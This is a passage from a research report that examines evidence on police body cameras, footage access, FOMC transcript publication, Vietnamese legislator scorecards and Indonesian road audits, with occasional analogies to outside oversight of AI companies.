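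Results differed more clearly by compliance. In the five studies where officers mostly followed the trial's instructions, use of force fell by 29.2% (interval 46.4% to 6.5%). In the ten where they often didn't, it rose by 20.1%, which was not statistically significant. Again, many of these are probably Ariel's sites, and a department whose officers follow instructions may be better run in other ways. The reviewers couldn't judge compliance in the remaining 11 studies.

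### A newer review of police reforms

The American Institutes for Research, a non-profit research organisation, published *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 18 American studies of attempts to reduce police use of force. Ten of the studies concerned cameras, and the others covered measures such as de-escalation training, limits on Tasers and federal oversight. Force fell by 11% (interval from a 25% fall to a 5% rise) and complaints fell by 18% (from a 39% fall to a 12% rise), but neither result was statistically significant.

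These figures describe police reforms in general. The review's closest estimate for cameras comes from 13 studies of policies rather than training, ten of which tested cameras. Across those 13 studies, force and complaints together fell by 16%, with an interval from a 32% fall to a 4% rise. This is similar to the Campbell result, but the two reviews share several trials, including Rialto and Orlando, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

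Jefferys and colleagues also compared studies by whether officers had volunteered. In the two studies of volunteers, the Orlando and Las Vegas trials, force and complaints fell by 31% (interval from 8% to 48%). In the ten studies where participation was compulsory, they fell by 8%, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups of studies could also be due to chance.

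Both trials assigned cameras at random among volunteers, but the cameras may have worked better because the people wearing them were willing to use them. If so, a trial among AI developers that volunteered for outside scrutiny could overstate the effect of the same scrutiny on a company that resisted it.

### How a real effect can look small

Suppose cameras reduce force by 20%, so that officers assigned cameras use force 80 times where they would otherwise have used it 100 times. Officers in the comparison group have no cameras of their own, but a colleague has one at half of their calls. If that camera restrains them just as much, they use force 50 times at the calls without a camera and 40 times at the calls with one, or 90 times in total. The measured reduction is then from 90 to 80, or about 11%.

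In general, if *r* is the true reduction and *c* is the share of the comparison group's calls with a camera present:

*measured reduction = r(1 − c) ÷ (1 − rc)*

Now suppose there is no contamination, but officers record only 43% of events, about the rate in Milwaukee, and a camera has no effect unless it is recording. Then 57 of the 100 incidents happen as before, and the other 43 fall by a fifth to 34.4. The total is 91.4, a reduction of 8.6%. This assumes that officers are equally likely to record every kind of event. If they leave the camera off when they expect to use force, the reduction is smaller.

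Contamination makes 11% an underestimate of what would happen if every officer had a camera, and a better trial can fix this. But 8.6% is correct for a department that hands out cameras and gets 43% of events recorded, and the remedy there is for officers to record more.

With both problems at once, officers assigned cameras use force 91.4 times and the comparison group 95.7 times, so the measured reduction is only 4.5%. A trial would need more than 20 times as many incidents to detect that as reliably as a 20% reduction. The pooled fall of 6.8% could therefore be a diluted version of a much larger effect. Cameras could also have no effect, since contamination shrinks the measured size of a real effect but isn't evidence that one exists.

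### Assigning cameras by shift or by officer

Ariel, Sutherland and Sherman (2018), in *Preventing treatment spillover contamination in criminological field experiments*, argue that contamination meant the Washington trial could not test cameras fairly. They write that officers without cameras had a camera-wearing colleague present at 70% of calls. At that level, a true 20% reduction would look like 7%.

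The 70% figure is hard to reconcile with the Washington team's breakdown of calls, which shows that a camera was present at only about half of the calls that officers without cameras attended. Seventy percent is close to the share of all calls where anyone had a camera.

Washington's results excluded a measured fall in force of more than about 12%. If a camera was present at half of the comparison group's calls, the true fall could have been as large as about 21%, and if one was present at 70% of them, about 31%. This contamination could hide a halving of force only if cameras were present at about 86% of the comparison group's calls where force was likely. Coverage could be that high at a big fight. If half of all officers have cameras and three colleagues join an officer without one, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one of the three has a camera. But colleagues often arrive after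 the force has started, too late for their cameras to prevent it.

Ariel and colleagues prefer to randomise shifts, as they did in Rialto. Either everyone on a shift has a camera or nobody does, so officers in the comparison group never work beside someone wearing one. This also gives researchers more units to compare. They calculate that 1,000 shifts, which about 60 officers could work, are enough to detect a *d* of 0.178, while a trial that randomises 128 officers could detect only effects of about 0.5 or more.

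That comparison makes the shift design look better than it is, because a *d* for shifts and a *d* for officers are on different scales. Halving force in Rialto amounted to a *d* of only 0.14, so a trial of 1,000 shifts could easily miss even a reduction that large.

Yokum and colleagues object that shift trials are contaminated too, because officers carry habits from shifts with cameras into shifts without them, as may have happened in Rialto. If officers keep half of their new restraint on shifts without cameras, a 20% reduction again looks like 11%. Ariel and colleagues accept that some habits may carry over, but argue that officers have less to fear when there is no recording to review. The results from Santa Catarina give them some support, since the reduction in force there disappeared on days without cameras.

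In the Campbell review, results were similar whether trials assigned cameras by shift or by officer. Force fell by 7.1% in the 12 shift trials and by 7.2% in the nine officer trials. It fell by 7.3% in the four studies at lower risk of contamination, against 6.8% in the rest. If contamination were hiding a large effect in most studies, that gap would probably be bigger. But the interval for those four studies runs from a 39% fall to a 40% rise, which is too wide to show whether contamination is hiding such an effect.

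Researchers can also assign cameras to whole groups of officers when the groups rarely meet each other. In Fairfax County, Virginia, some squads patrol the same area on different days. With enough squads, researchers could give cameras to a random selection of them and avoid both kinds of contamination, though people in the area would still meet officers with and without cameras.

### When cameras change the count

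Better randomisation doesn't remove the bias that arises if cameras change what officers report. Suppose cameras reduce force from 100 incidents to 80, but officers report 90% of incidents with cameras and 70% without them. The department then counts 72 incidents with cameras and 70 without. Recorded force is 3% higher even though real force is 20% lower.

Lum and colleagues judged that this bias was probably present in every study that measured force. Like the Washington researchers, they expected it to be strongest for minor force. Arrest counts are less vulnerable, because an officer can hardly make an arrest without recording it.

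The New York trial that Judge Scheindlin ordered in her stop-and-frisk ruling shows the problem most clearly, although it concerns stops more than force. Researchers on the court monitor's team grouped the 40 precincts with the most complaints into 20 similar pairs and randomly chose one precinct in each pair to get cameras. Assigning cameras by precinct should have limited contamination. Officers on the afternoon and evening shift and plainclothes officers in anti-crime units wore the cameras for a year.

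*Body-worn Cameras, Lawful Police Stops, and NYPD Officer Compliance* (Braga, MacDonald and McCabe, 2022) reports results for 3,889 officers. Those with cameras received 21% fewer complaints and filed nearly 39% more stop reports. The researchers who assessed the reports were significantly more likely to find that stops, frisks and searches by officers with cameras lacked a constitutional justification.

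The court's monitor, Peter Zimroth, thought this result reflected a change in reporting, although read literally it means that cameras made policing less lawful. In his letter to the judge in *Twelfth Report of the Independent Monitor*, Zimroth (2020) explained that officers with cameras knew somebody could discover a missing report, so they began to report questionable stops that they would previously have kept quiet about.

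For example, officers in a hypothetical precinct might make 100 stops, 70 of them lawful and 30 unlawful. Without cameras, they report 60 of the lawful stops and 12 of the unlawful ones, so 83% of the 72 reported stops are lawful. With cameras, they report all 100. The number of reports rises by 39% and the lawful share falls to 70%, even though the officers make the same stops as before. The department now has records of 30 unlawful stops instead of 12.

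The trial doesn't prove that cameras led officers to report stops they would otherwise have left unreported, because officers with cameras could also have made more stops or worse ones. But their reported stops were less likely to involve an arrest or a summons, which fits this explanation because a stop that ends in neither is the easiest kind to leave unreported. Arrests also didn't change, so they give no sign of a general increase in enforcement.

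CrimeSolutions rates the New York programme "Ineffective". That rating is reasonable if the aim was to make stops more lawful within a year, but it is a poor guide to whether the cameras helped outsiders find unlawful stops. Similarly, if a new logging rule led an AI developer to report more safety incidents, the increase could just mean that staff had stopped leaving them out.

Researchers can avoid the problem by judging conduct from the footage instead of the officer's report. CUNY ISLG, a policy institute at the City University of New York, did this for the same court in *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025). Retired New York judges reviewed recordings of police encounters from two months of 2022, and CUNY ISLG reports that 19% of the reported stops were unconstitutional. This method can't show the effect of cameras, because officers without cameras have no footage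 to judge. It also misses unrecorded encounters.

The New York trial found no change in arrests that involved force. *Police Reform in Public Housing Contexts* (Braga, MacDonald and McCabe, 2024) later examined officers who patrol the city's public housing. It found that cameras reduced both force and complaints, and suggested that they can help reduce unconstitutional stops. It used data from 2015 to 2019 but did not assign cameras at random. The results could differ because of the longer period, the setting or the weaker design, so the later study doesn't overturn the trial.

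### Why complaints may fall

The pooled evidence is strongest on complaints, but complaints measure police conduct only indirectly. An incident becomes a complaint only if it upsets someone enough to report it, and cameras could affect the decision to report.

Someone who has exaggerated may drop a complaint after seeing the video. Others may have a good case but not complain because they worry that the recording shows them swearing or resisting. Either way, complaints fall without any change in the officer's behaviour. Cameras could also increase complaints by encouraging people who previously thought nobody would believe them.

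Lum and colleagues think complaints most likely fell because people filed fewer that officers consider frivolous. They base this partly on surveys of officers, who have an interest in seeing it that way. A complaint that looks frivolous to a sergeant may be part of a pattern that matters to residents. If front-desk staff use the video to talk people out of complaining, fewer complaints could mean the department has become harder to hold to account.

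Cameras probably affect complainants more after the encounter than during it. Lum and colleagues cite three studies in which most people didn't remember whether the officer had worn a camera, but these people may still learn about the video when they try to complain.

The fall in complaints in New York has several possible explanations. Officers may have been more polite, which would reduce complaints about rudeness without affecting arrests with force, or people may have been less willing to complain. Surveys found no meaningful difference in residents' opinions of the police, but Zimroth pointed out that these form over many years, so one year of cameras might not change them even if officers behaved better.

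### A few research teams

Teams from the University of Cambridge, always including Barak Ariel, produced 14 of the 30 studies in the Campbell review, and teams from Arizona State University produced five. Lum and colleagues found no significant difference between these teams' results and those of other researchers. Use of force fell by 6.3% in the Cambridge studies, 0.5% in the Arizona State studies and 10.4% in the rest, so there is no sign that the teams at either university made cameras look better than they are.

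The greater risk is that studies by one team share weaknesses. Pooling averages out chance errors, but not a flaw common to all the trials. All 12 shift trials came from Ariel's team, so comparing shift trials with officer trials is partly a comparison between teams.

His ten anonymous sites also strongly affect the averages. The reviewers couldn't tell where or when most of those trials took place, or much about how the departments used the cameras. Without these sites, the fall in force nearly doubles, from 6.8% to 12.8%, though it is still not significant (the interval runs from a 27.1% fall to a 4.4% rise). The increase in assaults on officers and resistance grows from 15.9% to 34.2%, which is borderline significant. The fall in complaints hardly changes, at 18.4%.

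Some critics think researchers have asked too narrow a question. Kate Henne of the Australian National University, who reviewed the research with two colleagues, told the university's magazine, ANU Reporter, that most evaluations cover only the encounter between the officer and the citizen, not what happens to the footage afterwards. Lum and colleagues conclude that researchers have not tested whether cameras make police departments more accountable. Counts of use-of-force incidents or complaints don't show whether anyone used the video to investigate an officer or who was allowed to see it.

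## Complaint files and release records: who gets to see the footage

A police department can record nearly every encounter and still keep the video to itself. The table shows who might want to see a body camera video in a typical American city and who can stop them from seeing it.

| Possible viewer | Usual route to the video | Who can block or overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| The officer who recorded it | Opens it directly | The department, through its policy |
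| Supervisors | Open it directly | Senior commanders, who decide what supervisors review |
| Internal investigators | Open it directly | The chief, who can set aside their findings |
| Prosecutors | A request, or direct access in some places | The department |
| Defence lawyers | The prosecutor, or a court order | The prosecutor or the department, unless a judge steps in |
| A civilian review board | A request, or direct access in a few cities | The department |
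| The public | Voluntary release, a records request or a lawsuit | The department, or a state law that exempts footage |

### Inside the department

Supervisors can watch footage of an unlawful stop and still approve it. In 2023, ProPublica reported that New York supervisors had reviewed video of a sample of street stops and judged every one proper. The court's monitor watched the same footage and found 37% of the stops unconstitutional. The sample may not have been typical, since retired judges who later reviewed stops from 2022 put the share at 19%. At either rate, supervisors who approve every stop they watch do nothing to deter unlawful ones.

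In Minneapolis, supervisors had access to two videos from 2017 of Derek Chauvin kneeling on people's necks. In one, he held down a 14-year-old boy for 15 minutes. The department cleared him both times, and three years later he murdered George Floyd. The city kept fighting to withhold the videos even after Chauvin pleaded guilty to federal charges in one of the cases.

Internal investigators are sometimes tougher, but the chief can overrule them. In 2017, New York officers shot and killed Miguel Richards, who was standing in his bedroom with a small knife, apparently in a mental health crisis. The department's investigators, who had all the video, called the shooting justified but said the officers should face disciplinary charges because Richards had posed no immediate danger and the officers hadn't waited for a supervisor's permission. The commissioner rejected that recommendation and instead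 took three vacation days from the officers for stopping for pizza on the way to the call.

Some departments also limit what a reviewer can do about misconduct found on video. ProPublica found that Philadelphia's policy bars supervisors from disciplining officers on the basis of spot checks, a rule the police union had pushed for. In the deterrence formula, this reduces the chance of a sanction from a random check to zero. Officers have some reason to want protection, since a supervisor with a grudge could search hours of video for trivial breaches. A narrower rule could prevent that and still allow discipline for serious misconduct.

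### What footage does for a review board

New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) investigates complaints of excessive force, abuse of authority, discourtesy and offensive language. It is independent of the police department, but the police commissioner makes the final decision on discipline.

CCRB (2020) analysed more than 300 full investigations with body camera footage. The board couldn't determine whether misconduct had occurred in 23% of them, compared with 51% of cases with no video. It substantiated 56% of discourtesy allegations with camera footage and 19% without, probably because body cameras record sound and most security cameras don't. Gotham Gazette reported in 2020 that the share of cases the board closed "on the merits" rose from 37% to 76% when it had the footage. Closing a case on the merits means deciding what happened and whether it broke the rules, so the figure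 includes cases in which video cleared the officer.

Cases with footage may differ from the rest in other ways, since officers partly choose what to record, but the board's results over time show a similar change. According to Newsday, the board couldn't determine the facts in 52% of the cases it closed in the decade before cameras became widespread, compared with 22% in 2024. The share of officers it couldn't identify fell from 21% to 12%. Together with the study of Chicago's gradual rollout, which allowed a better comparison, these results make a fairly strong case that footage helps investigators reach a decision.

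A more recent figure is weaker evidence, though it shows a larger gap. CCRB's *Executive Director's Monthly Report* (2026) shows that the board substantiated allegations in 40% of the June investigations that had video and in none of those without it. But the board substantiated allegations in 51 of its 127 full investigations overall, which is also 40%, so hardly any can have lacked video, and the 0% may rest on a single case.

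Force allegations need separate study because a recording can settle whether an officer swore at someone, but whether a shove was justified remains a matter of judgement. *The Influence of Body-Worn Camera Footage on Use-of-Force Investigations* (2025) uses the board's data to examine whether footage is associated with substantiating force allegations. In the first half of 2026, the board substantiated 27% of the discourtesy allegations it fully investigated and 5% of the force allegations. In 57% of the force allegations, it found that the officer had used the force described but that police rules allowed it.

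### Delay as a way to block access

For a long time, the board could get footage only through the department. It sent a written request to a liaison unit, which passed it to the legal unit, and then someone had to find the video. This was hard when the complainant didn't know the officer's name or badge number, because New York's cameras stored no location data. In nearly one in five cases, according to the board's 2020 analysis, the department said there was no footage and the board later learned that there was. Investigators also had to agree not to pursue any unrelated misconduct they saw in the video.

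The department usually withheld footage until it had finished its own investigation, which often took more than a year. State law generally requires disciplinary cases to begin within 18 months of the incident. In April 2019, an officer shot and killed Kawaski Trawick in his Bronx apartment. The board received the full video in January 2021, about 21 months later, and only after a judge had ordered the department to give it to a legal charity that had sued. The judge found that the department had withheld it in bad faith. In 2023, a police judge expressed "serious doubts" about the shooting officer's decisions but recommended no discipline because the board had filed its charges too late.

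An AI developer that controlled its own logs could use up a regulator's time limit in the same way, without altering or deleting anything.

Access has since improved. After the backlog reached nearly 800 requests in 2019, the department agreed to supply footage within 10 business days if it needed no redaction and within 25 days if it did. It also agreed to let investigators search for video themselves in a secure facility. The delays continued, and in December 2023 the department signed another agreement, promising footage within 90 days. By 2025, the board was obtaining body camera footage in 93% of its full investigations, according to CCRB's *Annual Report 2025*. At the end of June 2026, 137 requests were pending, 26 of them for at least 90 days.

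Better access didn't bring more discipline by itself. In 2024, the department dropped 890 disciplinary cases, saying the board had sent them too close to the 18-month limit, although the board had closed some of them more than 60 days before that limit. That year the commissioner imposed the recommended discipline, or something harsher, in only 30% of cases. In 2025, with the same cameras in use, a new approach to discipline under Commissioner Jessica Tisch ended these dismissals and raised the share to 84%.

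The penalties are mostly light. In the first half of 2026, the commissioner decided 206 cases in which the board had recommended its most serious kind of charge. None ended in dismissal, and 118 ended in ten days or less of suspension or lost vacation.

### Prosecutors and courts

Footage can also affect what happens in court. In Cincinnati in 2015, an officer who had killed a driver said his own life had been in danger. Footage from his body camera contradicted his account, and prosecutors charged him with murder, though they dropped the case after two mistrials. But most criminal cases with body camera footage are against members of the public. In those cases, the defence lawyer depends on both the police and the prosecutor for the footage, because a prosecutor can't share a video that the police never handed over.

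Across 12 studies of prosecutions and court outcomes, cameras had no significant average effect on any outcome, but the studies of domestic violence cases found large effects on most outcomes. This is plausible because video still shows the injuries and the state of the room if a victim later withdraws their account. But most of the domestic violence studies weren't randomised, and across all 12 studies, the randomised experiments found effects in the opposite direction on guilty outcomes. The domestic violence results may therefore reflect weaker study designs as much as the type of crime.

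### What the public gets to see

ProPublica counted 79 police killings in the United States in June 2022 that were recorded on body cameras. A year and a half later, police had released footage of 33 of them, or 42%. This was a journalists' count of a single month, so the national rate in other years could be quite different. But killings attract more public attention than almost anything else police do, so the release rate for ordinary encounters is probably much lower.

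In 2020, New York's police department said it would publish footage of critical incidents within 30 days. By late 2023 there had been 380 such incidents, and the department had met the deadline twice. It had released footage of only seven of that year's 28 shootings of civilians. A spokesperson pointed out that the promise had allowed for exceptions where the law or department policy required them, but didn't say which policies applied.

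A department can also release only the part that suits it. A week after officers shot Richards, New York's department published an edited compilation that stopped when they fired. The department described this compilation as showing the event in its totality. The full footage, which a judge ordered released in 2019, shows officers handcuffing him as he bled and more than three minutes passing before anyone gave him aid.

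In South Carolina, the law that required police to wear cameras also exempted the footage from public records requests. Sheriff's deputies there fired nearly 50 times at a young man in his truck in 2021, and the sheriff said the man had pointed a shotgun at them. The man survived, sued and obtained the video, which did not show him doing that. Someone without a lawyer, or with a less serious injury, would probably never have seen it.

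Waiting is riskier if the department might delete the video in the meantime. The retention period is how long a department keeps footage before deleting it, unless someone marks it as evidence. Many agencies keep video of routine traffic stops for less than a year. That is long enough for most complaints, which in Chicago arrived about 11 days after the incident on average. But in New York, a department generally has 18 months to discipline an officer, so if it deleted a video after a year, it could still charge the officer during the next six months but would no longer have the recording. A department can also delete a video too early because the officer labeled it incorrectly.

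### Footage that nobody watches

Even with full access, a review board with too few investigators would leave most of the video unwatched. According to ProPublica, the camera maker Axon stored about 6 terabytes of police footage in 2016 and more than 100 petabytes by 2024, enough for over 5,000 years of high-definition video. The review board in New York collected more than 7,500 hours in 2024, which would take one investigator over four years to watch. In June 2026, it fully investigated only 26% of the cases it closed, mostly because it could not get a statement from the person who complained. Staff shortages had also forced it to close some complaints without a full investigation.

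Software could make it easier to find the encounters worth watching. When ProPublica reported on Truleo, around 30 departments were using the program, which analyses body camera audio and flags behaviour such as swearing, interrupting people and muting microphones. Paterson, New Jersey, planned to use it to review all its footage. But most of the departments using Truleo wouldn't publish the results, and Seattle and Vallejo, California, cancelled their contracts after their police unions objected. Automated review can make supervisors more likely to notice misconduct while leaving outsiders no better informed.

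### Watching before writing

In many departments, officers can watch their own footage before they write a report or answer a complaint. New York's original policy let officers facing complaints do this. In a public consultation about the city's cameras, more than two-thirds of respondents said officers should have to write their reports before watching the footage.

Departments that let officers watch footage before writing their reports argue that memory is unreliable and that an honest mistake can look like a lie when it conflicts with the video. Critics worry about losing a separate source of evidence. *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports* (Anderson, Jones and Strange, 2025) cites an experiment in which people who reviewed footage changed their reports to include only what the camera had captured. An account written before viewing can describe what happened outside the frame and what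 the officer believed at the time. It can also expose a false claim, because the officer has not yet seen which claims the video would contradict.

Anderson and her colleagues tested how the public reacts to inconsistencies between an officer's report and the video. In their first experiment, 1,372 Americans read a report by a fictional officer who had shot a man in the leg and said he had seen a knife. The researchers told some participants that the video showed a knife and others that it didn't. They also varied whether the officer had supposedly watched the video before or after writing the report.

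On a seven-point scale, participants trusted the video more than the report by 0.39 points when the two agreed and by 2.17 points when they conflicted. About 46% said the officer should be found guilty if tried when the two conflicted, compared with 18% when they agreed. Participants thought it more reasonable for officers to write the report first, but the order made no detectable difference to participants' trust in the report.

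The result for guilt is harder to interpret than the result for trust. Participants who heard that the accounts agreed also learned that the man really had a knife, which is a reason to excuse the officer whether or not his report was accurate. In the second experiment, 208 people watched the same real video of an officer hitting a man with a baton. Being told that the report conflicted with the video again lowered trust in the report, but had no significant effect on judgements of guilt. The smaller sample and less serious force could also explain the lack of a significant effect on guilt.

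Officers are therefore right to expect that people will trust them less if their reports are inconsistent with the video. If viewing the footage first makes reports match, departments may gain trust by allowing it, even though the public disapproves when asked. Some of that trust would be undeserved, because the match would be weak evidence of the officer's honesty. A department could instead take the officer's account first, then let them watch the video and add a dated correction. It could also tell the public that honest witnesses often misremember details.

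### Reasons to restrict access

Body cameras record people in their homes, during medical emergencies and after assaults, and few of them chose to be filmed. The Washington State videos posted on YouTube show how unrestricted release can harm someone the police had only detained. Early release can also damage an investigation, since a witness who has seen the footage may describe it instead of what they remember. Departments that raise this concern about witnesses should also apply it to officers.

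Privacy is a much weaker argument against giving a review board access, because its investigators can watch a video without publishing it. The New York City Department of Investigation recommended in 2021 that the city's review board get direct access. In 2023, the police department told the city council that this would create an insurmountable conflict with state confidentiality laws. Chicago's oversight board already had direct access by then, which shows that it is workable, though not that New York law allows it. The Chicago board's investigators have also used the footage to get officers fired.

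A department can also ask the people whose privacy is at stake what they want. New York's police department said it had blurred the Richards footage to protect him and his family, but his parents said that nobody had asked them and that they wanted all of it released.

Delaying public release could protect an ongoing investigation. The delay needs a fixed end and somebody outside the department to enforce it, or it may turn out like New York's 30-day promise. Scheindlin, the judge who first ordered New York's cameras, now thinks an independent body should hold the footage. If each camera's files went automatically to an outside custodian, the police could keep a copy for investigations but could no longer mistakenly or dishonestly tell a review board that a video didn't exist. The custodian would cost money, and a second store of sensitive video would be another target for hackers, so it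 would need strict limits on who could search it.

### Whether access deters misconduct

Most studies of access to footage concern what happens after an incident, such as whether investigators reach a finding. Few test experimentally whether access changes how officers behave. New Orleans is an encouraging example. Its police department hired four auditors to review footage and check whether supervisors were flagging misconduct, and its civilian oversight agency had direct access to the footage. In a 2020 report, the agency noted declines in use of force and complaints, which the department credited to the cameras and the extra scrutiny. But the department was also making many other reforms under federal oversight, so the declines can't be attributed to access alone.

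Nahra (2025), in *This Is What Transparency Looks Like*, tested a related kind of transparency. In June 2020, New York State repealed a law known as 50-a, which had kept police disciplinary records secret. Nahra compared the number of incidents leading to substantiated complaints in New York City during the three months before and after the repeal, adjusting for arrests, large protests and other new police laws. The estimate was 1.66 fewer incidents a day, with a standard error of 1.29 and a 95% interval from about 4.2 fewer to 0.9 more.

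The confidence interval is too wide to support Nahra's conclusion that the repeal did not reduce misconduct. An analysis of 2018 to 2022 gave a smaller and more precise estimate of 0.91 fewer incidents a day, which was still not significant. The main study period also covered the start of the pandemic and the protests after Floyd's murder, when each day of large protests brought nearly eight extra incidents. Police unions had sued to stop the repeal, and an appeals court didn't reject their challenge until February 2021, so officers in the summer of 2020 may have doubted that anyone would soon read their files.

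The repeal seems to have helped journalists. Among articles that mentioned the review board, the share about police misconduct rose from an average of 14% in 2015 to 2019 to an average of 21% in 2020 to 2024. The protests probably account for some of the increase, but reporters also used the newly public records to identify senior officers with credible allegations against them.

A better test of deterrence would give a review board direct access to footage from a random half of a city's precincts and tell officers there about it. Every officer would still wear a camera, so any difference in conduct would come from who could watch the footage. To measure conduct, reviewers who didn't know which precincts had direct access could judge a random sample of encounters from both groups. This would be better than counting substantiated complaints, because direct access makes complaints easier to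 substantiate.

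## Studies of recorded leaders and audited organisations

Unlike patrol officers, the executives who decide how an AI company uses a new model have hardly anyone above them, and much of their work is discussing and approving things. Central bankers, legislators and companies that must be audited are closer comparisons. Researchers have studied all three when outsiders could suddenly see more of what they did, in most cases with a randomised trial.

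### Central bankers on the record

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates in the United States. Its 19 members are seven governors based in Washington and 12 presidents of regional reserve banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed that only the minutes survived. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chair, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held nearly complete transcripts. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, and from then on members could expect the public to read whatever they said.

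Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) tested this in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* by comparing what members said in the four years before the revelation with what they said in the four years after it. They looked separately at two parts of each meeting. In the economic discussion, members described the economy, mostly from prepared material. In the policy discussion, Greenspan proposed what to do about interest rates and the others responded.

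In the policy discussion, members made 16% fewer statements after the revelation and asked 29% fewer questions, but they spoke 30% more words and used 45% more numbers. It looks as if they were reading from scripts. But the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed short interjections, and the economy members were discussing had changed.

The researchers therefore mainly compared newer members with more experienced ones. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's ability, so newcomers have more to gain or lose when their words become public. They also repeated the analysis with a false date, October 1990, when nothing relevant had happened. The table shows the change in the gap between a newcomer and a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a share of the committee's earlier average.

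| Newcomers compared with veterans | After October 1993 | After the false date |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used, economic discussion | +48% | +48% |
| Time spent on data, economic discussion | +24% | −18% |
| Numbers used, policy discussion | +78% | −27% |
| Statements, policy discussion | −34% | −19% |
| Questions, policy discussion | −52% | −24% |
| Estimated chance of voicing no dissent | +3.5% | −0.1% |

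All the changes after 1993 in the table are statistically significant, and none of those after the false date are. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication made newcomers prepare better but also conform more. In the economic discussion, newcomers brought more data and raised topics that their colleagues hadn't. In the policy discussion, they gave their opinion of other people's arguments less often and kept to fewer topics.

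Both conclusions are plausible, but the sizes of the effects are uncertain. The false date produced the same 48% increase in the use of numbers in the economic discussion, so that result is weak evidence of better preparation. The other two measures of preparation are stronger evidence because they moved the opposite way after the false date. The evidence on dissent is also fragile. The 3.5% comes from a statistical model of the topics that dissenters tend to raise, and the researchers found no significant effect when they used a record of spoken disagreements that another economist had compiled from the transcripts.

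They then asked whether the committee gained or lost information overall. They measured a member's influence by whether other people later talked about the topics that member had raised. Newcomers' influence on the next meeting rose by 1% to 6% relative to veterans', depending on the method, and their influence on Greenspan rose by 2% to 12%. The researchers take this as a sign that better preparation outweighed conformity. However, a newcomer who had become good at guessing what the chair would want to talk about next would also score well on this measure. Hansen and colleagues say their findings don't show that interest rate decisions improved.

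Members could also move their disagreements out of the meetings. Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Calomiris (2020) argues that members now settle potentially embarrassing disagreements before they vote. His figures imply that governors cast 204 of the committee's 373 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993, but only 4 of 76 between 1994 and 2013. The transcripts may not be the cause, since Greenspan may have become more dominant in Washington. Private talks with governors can't explain the main findings on newcomers, which got stronger when Hansen and colleagues left out every governor except the chair.

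### Legislators whose critics had power over them

Fed members risked mainly their reputations, but Vietnam's legislators have more to fear because the Communist Party controls who can stand for election. Twice a year, delegates to the National Assembly question government ministers for two days. The assembly publishes transcripts, but in files of 200 pages or more, so a voter could hardly find out what any one delegate had said.

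In 2010, Malesky, Schuler and Tran worked with VietnamNet, Vietnam's leading online newspaper, to publicise what delegates said in the National Assembly (*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, 2012). They randomly chose 144 of 462 delegates and gave each a page on the newspaper's website. During the session, VietnamNet updated each page daily with the delegate's words and a scorecard, which included how many of the delegate's questions criticised the government. It also sent each of these delegates a letter about the page. Visitors viewed the delegates' pages more than 800,000 times.

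The pages had no detectable effect on the number of questions the average delegate asked, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that they were harmless. The 95% interval runs from about 0.3 fewer questions per delegate to 0.3 more, and delegates without a page asked only about 0.34 each.

The pages seemed to have more effect in provinces with more internet access. In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, which had about eight internet subscriptions per 100 people, the researchers estimate that having a page led delegates to ask one fewer question and reduced the critical share of their questions by about 12 percentage points. These delegates also gave more speeches on draft laws, which rarely embarrass a minister. As at the Fed, people made more visible effort and challenged each other less.

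This part of the study is weaker than the random assignment suggests, because nobody assigned internet access at random. The estimate for high internet use also depends heavily on a few unusual places. Malesky and colleagues suggest, for example, that provincial leaders in these places had better chances of a top national job and so may have told their delegates to keep quiet. Anderson replied to the study in *Sunshine works*, a World Bank paper that takes a more favourable view of transparency.

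The following year, delegates who'd had a page were about 10 percentage points less likely to be on the ballot again. The confidence interval runs from 20 points less likely to 1 point more, so the difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. Only 36% of all delegates stood again. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had reacted to the pages, and attribute the difference to party officials. Among delegates with a page, those who had asked more questions won smaller shares of the vote, ran in harder districts and got fewer promotions. But delegates chose how many questions to ask, so the researchers treat this evidence of punishment as tentative.

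The pages exposed the delegates who asked questions more than the ministers who had to answer them, much as a body camera shows more of the public than of the officer wearing it. Requiring an AI company to publish the names of employees who objected to a release might likewise expose the people least able to protect themselves, while the chief executive still controlled their promotions.

### Auditors and villagers

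It is easier to check whether somebody spent money on a road than whether a quieter meeting leads to worse decisions. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road as part of a national development programme. A typical village received about $8,800, and government auditors normally checked about 4% of these projects. After the villages received their funding, but before construction began, Olken randomly chose some villages and told them that auditors would definitely come.

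Olken measured the result independently of the auditors. His engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate how much material the villages had used, and asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. He counted the difference between the official cost and the engineers' estimate as missing spending, after using test roads to allow for material that builders normally lose. Police trials usually lack an independent check like this.

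The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Since 24% was missing on average across all the villages, this implies a fall from about 28% to just under 20%. Olken calculated that the audits were worth their cost.

A 25-fold increase in the chance of an audit removed less than a third of the missing spending. The deterrence formula helps explain this, because sanctions remained uncertain even when an audit was guaranteed. Most of the auditors' findings were procedural and wouldn't have proved a crime, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Embarrassment was a more realistic threat, because auditors read their findings aloud at an open village meeting and officials who had stolen money might have to return it in public. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, which suggests that some replaced one kind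 of corruption with another.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking themselves. The officials in charge of each road had to explain their spending at a village meeting before receiving the next payment. Usually only 30 to 50 people came, most of them from the village elite. In some villages, Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations, and in others it added anonymous comment forms, which villagers returned in sealed boxes.

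The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, and people at these meetings were more likely to talk openly about corruption. But neither the invitations nor the comment forms detectably reduced missing spending overall. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because workers cared whether they got paid, but they had no effect on missing materials, which made up about three-quarters of the cost. Everyone benefits a little from a road with enough gravel in it, so each villager could leave the checking to somebody else. The comment forms helped only where schools distributed them, because village leaders could otherwise direct them to their supporters.

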